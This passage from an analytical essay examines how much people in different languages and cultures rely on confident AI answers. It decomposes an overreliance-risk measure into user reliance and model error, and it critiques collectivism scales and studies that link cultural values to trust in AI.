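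Part of the effect may come from how the researchers chose the phrases. They used phrases that the models had produced in each language instead of translating a single set. GPT-4o's most common weak phrases in English were ones like "it could be" and "it might be". In Japanese they included phrases meaning "I think it is" and "I think it is correct". Raters classed "I think it is" as moderate in French and German. The weak phrases in the Japanese test may therefore have expressed more confidence than the English ones, which would have given people better reason to rely on them.

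In a newer study, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), native speakers of seven languages rated how sure an AI sounded in 80 answers per language. For each answer, they estimated the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to give it. Japanese raters gave confident phrases lower values than raters in any other language did. If this also holds for bilinguals, they relied more on confident Japanese answers even though the phrases probably sounded less sure to them.

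Japanese raters also disagreed more about what phrases meant. For 25% of the Japanese answers, the raters' ranges split into two groups that did not overlap, compared with 14% in English and 4% in German. One such answer translates as "I can't assert it, but it may be a." Some raters took this double hedge to mean almost no confidence, and others low to moderate confidence. An average rate of discounting could therefore combine people who ignore such hedges with people who take them seriously. But Terranova and colleagues kept only seven to ten raters per language, so a few unusual raters could have shifted the results.

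### Multiplying reliance by error

Relying on a confident answer does harm only if the answer is wrong. Rathi and colleagues therefore defined

overreliance risk = share of confident answers that people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

Out of 1,000 confident answers from GPT-4o in English, about 113 are wrong, and people rely on 66.3% of those, or about 75 (7.5% of all confident answers). In Japanese, about 149 are wrong, and people rely on 78.9% of those, or about 117 (11.7%).

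| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o: confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o: overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: confident answers that were wrong | 35.6% | 42.8% | 66.4% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B: overreliance risk | 23.6% | 23.4% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
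| Llama 3.1 8B: confident answers that were wrong | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: overreliance risk | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

The risk with GPT-4o is 1.57 times as high in Japanese as in English. Because the formula is a product, this ratio splits into two factors:

1.57 = 1.19 (more reliance by users) × 1.32 (more errors by the model)

More of the increase comes from the model. If only the users' reliance had changed, the risk would have risen from 7.5% to 8.9%. If only the error rate had changed, it would have risen to 9.9%. With the Llama models, the errors account for even more of the increase, with factors of 1.49 for the larger model and 1.83 for the smaller one. (Meta did not officially support Japanese in either.)

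Rathi and colleagues write that Japanese participants are 1.5 times more susceptible to overreliance than English participants. This wording attributes the whole increase to the participants, but most of it would remain even if Japanese participants relied on confident answers as often as English participants do.

People relied on confident answers less in French and German than in English, but with GPT-4o they were at higher risk of accepting a wrong answer, because more of the confident answers were wrong. French speakers defer to AI less than English speakers, but a researcher who counted only accepted wrong answers might conclude the opposite.

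### Checking the calculation

Participants in this experiment never saw a complete answer, so none of them accepted a wrong one. The 11.7% is a prediction that combines their choices about geography trivia with GPT-4o's mistakes on exam questions in dozens of subjects. People might be more careful with a medical question than with one about the capital of Kiribati.

Multiplying the two rates also gives an exact result only if people rely on wrong confident answers as often as on right ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough test from an earlier experiment. It used the same kind of trivia with participants in the United States, but some versions showed the full answer and gave feedback. When the AI was overconfident, people relied on 81% of its confident answers overall and 73% of the wrong ones, so using the overall rate would have overstated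 the risk by only about a tenth.

The English reliance figure is a bigger problem for dividing the difference in risk between users' reliance and the model's errors. The factor of 1.19 compares 45 Japanese speakers reading Japanese with all 135 participants reading English. If the French speakers relied equally on confident answers in both languages, the Japanese speakers' own increase would be 1.19 only if the German speakers relied on confident answers 78% of the time in English, 16 points more than in German. If the German speakers' gap was smaller, the Japanese speakers' increase was smaller too, and the model's errors explain even more of the difference in risk.

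The reliance figures are also imprecise. Each person saw only five confident phrases per language, so the Japanese figure comes from about 225 choices. Its margin of error is between 5 and 12 points, depending on how similar each person's five choices were.

The comparison of error rates may also be unreliable. GPT-4o often failed to include a marker when asked, and Rathi and colleagues dropped those answers. They kept 77% of its answers in Japanese but only 29% in English. If GPT-4o tended to include markers when answering easier questions in English, its English error rate would look too low. Translation mistakes in the questions could also have made the model seem worse in other languages.

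A more basic limitation is that the formula gives the risk *per confident answer*, while users care about the risk per question. GPT-4o was confident in 42% of its marked English answers, so about 3.1% of those answers (0.42 × 7.5%) would be confident, wrong and relied upon. In Japanese, it would reach the same level if it were confident 27% of the time. Since 59% of its Japanese markers were weak, its confident share was at most 41% and could have been below 27%. Confident mistakes might therefore mislead people less often in Japanese than in English. A full comparison would add the mistakes from every kind of answer:

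total risk = sum over marker types of (how often the AI uses it × how often it is then wrong × how often people rely on it)

Weak markers would matter a lot in this sum for Japanese, because GPT-4o used them so often and people discounted them.

Plain answers, which carry no marker of certainty or uncertainty, would matter most in ordinary use. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine 2023 models exam questions without requesting a marker, only 5% of the answers contained one. Their American participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on confident ones, while the bilingual participants relied on plain answers more often than on confident ones.

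Rathi and colleagues left Mandarin out of the reliance experiment because the models produced too few weak markers in it. GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong most often in Mandarin, at 18%. If Mandarin speakers relied on these answers only as often as people do in English, their overreliance risk would be about 11.9%, slightly above the Japanese figure. A study of Chinese users could therefore find high overreliance even if those users had no special respect for AI.

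### Errors and confidence in newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and later models make fewer mistakes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4o's direct successor gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error. If errors fell by that proportion in every language, the risk would drop to 4.2% in English and 6.6% in Japanese, but the ratio between them would still be 1.57. The ratio would change only if errors fell by a larger proportion in one language than in the other.

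The best models seem to have nearly closed the gap in accuracy. GPT-4o's score in Japanese was 95% of its English score. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports that on a similar set of exam questions, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.5% of its English score in Japanese and German and 99.6% in French. If such a model got 90% of answers right in English, it would get 10% wrong in English and 10.45% wrong in Japanese, or 1.05 times as many. If people still relied on confident Japanese answers 1.19 times as much as on English ones, their greater reliance would account for most of the difference in risk, whereas with GPT-4o the difference in error rates accounted for most of it.

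Smaller and cheaper models fall further below their English scores in other languages. Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 97.4% of its English score in Japanese, which on the same assumption gives an error ratio of 1.23. In Yoruba it reaches 87%, which would mean more than twice as many errors as in English.

These scores cover all answers, and the gap can be wider among confident ones. GPT-4o made 1.20 times as many errors in Japanese as in English overall, but 1.32 times as many when it sounded sure. This happens if a model's confidence falls less than its accuracy. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, found this in 25 recent models that give a probability for each possible answer. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8.

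Du and colleagues also set a confidence threshold for each model so that 5% of the answers above it were wrong in English. At the same threshold, 6.4% were wrong in German, 6.5% in French, 6.9% in Chinese and 10% in Tamil. The German and French error rates are about 30% higher than the English one, not much less than the 37% and 42% for GPT-4o's confident answers. The study did not include Japanese, and it measured confidence by probabilities rather than phrases. Terranova and colleagues included Japanese and also found that confidence matched accuracy best in English, though the lead over French was not statistically significant. They tested small and medium-sized open models, which may do worse than the leading commercial ones.

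How confident a model sounds can also vary between languages for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* analysed about 310,000 conversations on subjective questions in 20 languages, controlling for the task, the topic and users' expressed values. Claude was most inclined to foreground its own uncertainty in Dutch and to give a polished, confident answer in Indonesian. People using the same model in Dutch and Indonesian may therefore be responding to different degrees of expressed confidence, which a survey of how much they rely on it would not reveal.

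Error rates do not necessarily follow the divide between individualist and collectivist countries either. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found that models make up information less often in English and German than in Danish and Icelandic, which have much less training text. Denmark scores higher than Germany on Hofstede's individualism scale, yet a Dane who relied on these models as readily as a German would accept more false statements.

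## Problems in measuring collectivism

Most research on culture and AI compares countries and assumes that one is more collectivist than the other. Few studies measure collectivism itself. Psychologists who have measured it with questionnaires have often failed to find the expected difference between countries.

### Questionnaires that found no difference

Many collectivism questionnaires appeared in the 1990s, and scholars of East Asia expected people there to score higher than people in the West. *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (Talhelm, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Talhelm was a research assistant at the University of Michigan about 20 years ago, leading cultural psychologists told him that collectivism scales "don't work". In one pair of studies, for example, researchers asked people in China and the United States how much they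 valued independence. The first found no difference, and in the second the Chinese participants valued independence more.

A later review of 76 studies that gave such questionnaires to people in East Asia and the West found no reliable difference in collectivism. *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the scales were no better than chance at detecting the expected gap. One meta-analysis concluded that Japan was less collectivist than the United States. *Beyond the 'East-West' Dichotomy* (2016) reports that questionnaires about the independent and interdependent self also frequently fail to show the predicted differences, and that researchers have relied too much on comparing North Americans with East Asians.

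Either the questionnaires are faulty or the expected difference doesn't exist. Vivian Vignoles, a psychologist whom Harris quotes, leans towards the second. Japanese psychologists have argued since the late 1990s that the collectivist picture of their society is a stereotype dating from the Second World War. If they are right, any difference between Japanese and American reactions to AI needs another explanation.

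### Response styles and reference groups

Researchers who blamed the questionnaires had two main explanations. One was response style, because people in some cultures have a stronger habit of agreeing with survey statements. Suppose the true averages on a 1-to-5 collectivism scale are 3.0 in one country and 3.4 in another, but a habit of agreeing adds 0.4 to the first country's score. Both countries then score 3.4. This could hide higher collectivism in East Asia only if Westerners agreed more readily. If East Asians agreed more readily, the habit would exaggerate the gap.

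The other explanation was that people compare themselves with their compatriots, which psychologists call the reference group effect. For example, an American might have a true collectivism of 3.5 in a country that averages 3, and a Japanese person 4.5 in a country that averages 4. Both are half a point above the people around them, so they may tick the same answer. If everyone answered this way, all countries would have the same average score.

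Such a scale would still rank people correctly within each country. It could therefore show whether the more collectivist Japanese rely on AI more than other Japanese people do, though it would be useless for comparing Japan with the United States. The reference group effect also explains why the two countries might score the same better than it explains why Japan might score lower. Japan would score lower only if people misjudged how collectivist their compatriots are, or if the scale had some other flaw.

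### Separating warmth from duty

Talhelm and colleagues accept that evidence supports both explanations, but argue that the main mistake was conceptual, because the older scales mix two kinds of collectivism. One, which they call "warm fuzzy" collectivism, is a general warmth towards other people. It includes feeling and expressing positive emotions about others, rejecting competition and self-interest, and extending goodwill to everyone, with little distinction between close and distant relationships. The other, "responsibilism", consists of duties to particular people, such as parents, relatives and friends.

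ResponseSource's *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, a press release about the research, gives one example of warmth and one of duty. The first is the statement "To me, pleasure is spending time with others", and the second is the belief that families should care for ageing parents at home. A person could easily hold one view without the other.

Statements about competition and relationships can produce the opposite of the expected result. *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists* (Rutar, 2026) gives two examples from the study, in which participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7. Cultural psychologists overwhelmingly guessed that Americans would agree more than Chinese participants that "winning is everything", but Americans averaged 2.3 and Chinese participants 3.5. The psychologists also expected Chinese participants to agree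 more that their relationships mattered more than their accomplishments, but Americans averaged 4.6 and Chinese participants 3.7.

The older explanations don't fit these answers well. A habit of agreeing would have raised the Chinese averages on both statements, but one was higher and the other lower. The two countries' averages also differed by about a point on each statement, though they should have been closer if people were comparing themselves with their compatriots.

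A scale that mixes warmth and duty can hide real differences between countries, as in this invented example.

| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about warmth | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Statements about duty | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Whole scale, half of each | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The two countries differ by a full point on both kinds of statement, but a researcher who looked only at the total would find them identical.

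*Where (Who) Are Collectives in Collectivism?* (Brewer and Chen, 2007) points out that most items on collectivism scales are about personal relationships, and few are about groups. Someone devoted to three close friends may care little about their company or nation, so loyalty to a group is arguably a third meaning of "collectivism".

### Results from 100 countries

Talhelm's team gave the responsibilism scale to 12,247 people in 100 countries with about 90% of the world's population. Africa and South Asia scored highest, followed by East, Southeast and Central Asia. North America, Europe and Australia scored lowest. The new scale overlapped little with eight of the most-cited collectivism scales.

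A scale could show the expected East–West difference just because its designers picked statements that Asians happen to agree with, so the researchers tested how well scores predict things outside the questionnaire (predictive validity). According to ResponseSource, these included how much people donate blood to family rather than strangers, how many people live alone, and whether people expect a friend to lie for them in court. Responsibilism predicted them better than the older scales did. Rutar notes that it also correlates with the Global Collectivism Index, a recent measure that scores countries on behaviour and emphasises family ties.

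Some of these tests provide stronger evidence than others. A country where people believe in caring for ageing parents at home will have fewer people living alone, so that result comes close to measuring the same thing twice. Income could also contribute, because people in richer countries can more easily afford to live alone. Blood donation and false testimony are further from the wording of the scale, so they are better evidence.

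All of these outcomes, though, reflect putting close relationships first. Someone who defines collectivism as concern for society as a whole would choose different outcomes, such as returning a stranger's lost wallet, which is *less* common in high-responsibilism cultures. The test therefore shows that the new scale is a good measure of duty to close others. Whether that duty should be called "collectivism" is a question of definition that more data cannot settle.

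The study appeared in September 2026 and has attracted little published criticism. In a short commentary, *Defining collectivism as duties in relationships rather than generalized warmth*, Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, grants that the study may have found a mischaracterisation of collectivism. But he also calls its terminology loaded and suspects that it may be an attempt to mislead readers. "Warm fuzzy" is an unflattering name for the kind of collectivism more common in the West, but this complaint concerns the labels and would not change any of the results.

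*Individualism–Collectivism*, a reconstruction of Hofstede's dimension, is a more serious rival. It defines individualism as freedom rather than conformity, tolerance of differences rather than exclusion, and equality rather than discrimination. Individualism in this sense is higher in societies with more economic development and stable institutions. It is not linked to selfishness or competitiveness, which agrees with the American answers about winning. But a person can believe both in looking after their parents and in letting others live as they please, so a country may be collectivist on Talhelm's scale and individualist on this one.

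### Using a country as a stand-in for collectivism

If responsibilism is a sound measure, researchers who compared China or India with the United States chose countries that differ in one kind of collectivism. But China and the United States also differ in warmth, in the opposite direction, so warmth is another possible cause of any difference in how people in the two countries respond to AI.

The choice of scale also changes which countries we would expect to defer to AI most. Hofstede's original scores make India much less collectivist than South Korea. Responsibilism places South Asia above East Asia, so we would expect Indians to defer more. In the 35-country survey of delegation, Indians were more willing than South Koreans to hand social roles to AI. The writing experiments also fit the responsibilism ranking, since Indians kept more AI text than Americans did, but Japanese participants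 who used the drafts did not.

Some results don't fit this pattern. The Philippines is in Southeast Asia, another high-scoring region, but had the highest concern about AI in a 29-country survey. In the drone simulation, Indian participants trusted a human expert more than an AI, while participants in OECD countries trusted the AI more.

Choosing a new scale to fit old results increases the risk of a false positive. A researcher who tries nine unrelated scales, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 37% chance of finding at least one that seems to work (1 − 0.95⁹). Real collectivism scales overlap somewhat, which lowers the figure, but researchers should still choose their scale before looking at the data.

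Two studies that cite Hofstede may assign different individualism scores to the same country, because The Culture Factor replaced its scores in 2023. Komisarof and Akaliyski explain that the change came from concerns that the original data were old and unrepresentative and that the questions did not capture individualism well.

### What the older scales may have measured

Studies that used an older scale may also miss an effect of duty because the scale combines duty with warmth. Suppose half of a scale measures warmth and half measures duty, the two are unrelated within a country, and only duty affects reliance on AI, with a correlation of 0.30. The whole scale will then correlate with reliance at only 0.21 (0.30 ÷ √2), and a researcher would need about twice as many participants to detect the effect as with a scale that measures only duty. A null result from the combined scale is therefore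 weak evidence that duty has no effect on reliance.

Positive results can mislead too. Westjohn and colleagues found that Americans who scored higher on a collectivism scale sent more money to an unknown partner in a trust game. If the scale mostly measured warmth towards people in general, we would expect high scorers to trust a stranger, and we would learn little from the result about people with strong duties to their families.

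Warmth towards people cannot easily explain the national differences in what people want from AI either. On Ge and colleagues' nine-item measure, Chinese respondents were much keener than Americans on an AI with feelings and personal connections, yet Americans agree more with the warm statement about relationships. Wanting a warm AI therefore seems to be distinct from feeling warmly about people.

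### Whether duty to close others extends to a machine

Responsibilism gives no direct reason to defer to AI. Its duties are to particular people, such as the mother who raised someone or the friend who once lent them money, and nobody owes a chatbot such a duty. A culture that distinguishes sharply between close and distant relationships might even group machines with strangers.

Feeling a duty to friends and family does not always mean trusting them, either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong* describes research in Ghana, where people were much more likely than Americans to believe that their friends were secretly plotting against them. Someone can feel obliged to house a cousin and still doubt what the cousin says. So even if people came to treat an AI as family, they would not necessarily believe it.

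Duty could affect reliance through other people. If a father tells his son to follow a health app, the son may follow it out of respect for his father, even when the app is wrong. But then the authority belongs to the father, and the son would be expected to stop as soon as his father changes his mind. Duty could equally make people more careful. A woman who manages her parents' savings has more reason to check an AI's investment advice than someone risking only their own money.

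An AI that treats everyone alike may also conflict with duty to friends. People who expect a friend to lie for them in court put a personal tie ahead of an impartial rule, which an algorithm that applies one rule to everybody would not do. This runs against Esade's suggestion that uniform procedures appeal to collectivists because they seem fair.

Warmth extends more naturally to a machine because it does not depend on who the other party is, so a person inclined to think well of everyone might also think well of an AI. But this kind of collectivism is more common in the West, so it would make Americans more accepting of AI than Chinese people are, and the trust surveys found the opposite.

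Researchers could test these ideas by giving all participants the same AI advice while varying whether a parent had recommended the system and whether the decision affected the participant, a relative or a stranger. If duty matters, people with high responsibilism scores should respond most to these changes.

### Collectivists and biased recommendations

*Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations*, which predicted that collectivists would question biased AI more, measured each participant's values. Gupta and colleagues surveyed 387 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined that they and a friend were practically identical except in race or, in a second version, in gender. They then read seven scenarios in which an automated system treated the friend worse. For example, a bank's app charged the friend higher interest, or an airport kiosk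 sent the friend to an immigration officer. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to question each outcome.

The data matched the prediction. The table shows how many points the rating rose for each extra point on a value, with the other values, age, gender and internet use held constant.

| Value | Racial bias | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Collectivism | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Masculinity | 0.16 | 0.24 |
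| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Power distance | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Long-term orientation | No significant effect | No significant effect |

A person at the top of the collectivism scale would therefore rate their likelihood of questioning racial bias almost a point higher than a person at the bottom. The statistical test overstated the precision of this result because it treated each person's seven answers as independent. Even if those answers had been perfectly correlated, the effect of collectivism would remain significant for both racial and gender bias, but the effect of uncertainty avoidance on questioning gender bias would not.

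Gupta and colleagues expected people high in power distance, meaning those who accept hierarchy, to question the AI less, which would follow if respect for authority extended to machines. They found no sign that these people did.

Gupta and colleagues measured collectivism by asking participants whether group success, loyalty and welfare matter more than individual success, gain and rewards. These statements measure loyalty to a group, not general warmth or a sense of duty to people one is close to. They dropped two statements about whether being accepted by a group matters more than independence, because these fitted poorly with the rest. The dropped statements were the most closely related to the claim that individualists protect their autonomy from AI.

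The masculinity result gives reason to doubt participants' answers. Psychologists use the term for valuing assertiveness and achievement, but this questionnaire measured it with statements such as "It is preferable to have a man in a high-level position". People who agreed with these statements were *more* likely to say they would question an AI that was biased by gender. Gupta and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that such people believe in merit. A simpler explanation is that some participants chose high numbers throughout. This is the same response style problem, and it could also have inflated the effect of collectivism. It cannot explain everything, though, because agreeing with the power distance statements did not predict questioning the AI.

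Participants only said what they would do, and the scenarios made the unfairness obvious, whereas overreliance usually involves errors that people fail to notice. The bias also always hurt the friend and spared the participant, so questioning it meant standing up for a friend. If the bias had favoured the friend, a collectivist might well have kept quiet.

### Cultural values in an AI-aided task

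Schwanz, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Cultural Values on Human-AI Collaboration in a Decision-Making Task*, recorded behaviour instead of intentions. They tested 103 people at a university in the American Midwest, 81% of them South Asian. Each participant completed 1,155 trials, judging whether a display contained more squares or more diamonds. One block of trials had no AI. In two others, an AI marked its answer on a confidence scale, and it was right 80% of the time in one block and 60% in the other.

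More collectivist participants were slightly less accurate, by one or two percentage points for each point on the collectivism scale, but only when they had no AI and a larger shape surrounded the small ones. Schwanz and colleagues infer that collectivists used the AI to their benefit regardless of its accuracy. That may be true, but two small effects are weak evidence for it. The researchers tested five values against four outcomes in nine conditions, or 180 relationships, and about nine of those would be significant by chance if none were real.

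Participants were also much better at the task than the AI. They averaged 93% accuracy in every block, so the weaker AI, which was right 60% of the time, could help them little. Participants made mistakes in only 7% of trials, while the weaker AI was wrong in 40%, so they followed at most about 18% of its wrong answers. The paper does not report whether collectivists followed wrong answers more often than others.

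People with higher power distance scores responded faster, though no more accurately, when the AI was 80% accurate. Schwanz and colleagues suggest that these participants may have viewed the AI as an authority figure. But they were faster by about the same amount when there was no AI, so authority is not needed to explain their speed.

Schwanz and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Viberg and colleagues in which more collectivist teachers were more concerned about using AI. If collectivists are cautious on behalf of others, they would have more reason for concern when deciding whether to bring AI into a classroom, where it affects pupils, than when counting squares.

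### Where researchers study trust in AI

Most research on trust in AI comes from a few countries. Everett and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 studies, whose counts by country add up to 626. The United States accounts for 146, China for 121 and India for 50, which together make up just over half. Sub-Saharan Africa, where people score among the highest on responsibilism, accounts for three, two in Lesotho and one in South Africa.

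Averages for the less studied countries can therefore depend on very few studies. Norway has the second-highest average trust in the review, at 80 out of 100, based on only two studies. Japan averages 56 across nine studies, below the United States at 61 and China at 70. Whether East Asians appear to trust AI more or less than Americans would therefore depend on whether a researcher compared Americans with Chinese or Japanese participants.

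The American and Indian studies also covered different uses of AI. Of the American studies, 24 were about health care and 5 about shopping, while 3 of the Indian studies were about health care and 14 about shopping. Part of any gap between the two countries may come from comparing medical software with shopping assistants. To assess the effects of trust, 144 studies measured what people intended to do, and only 8 measured whether people followed a recommendation.
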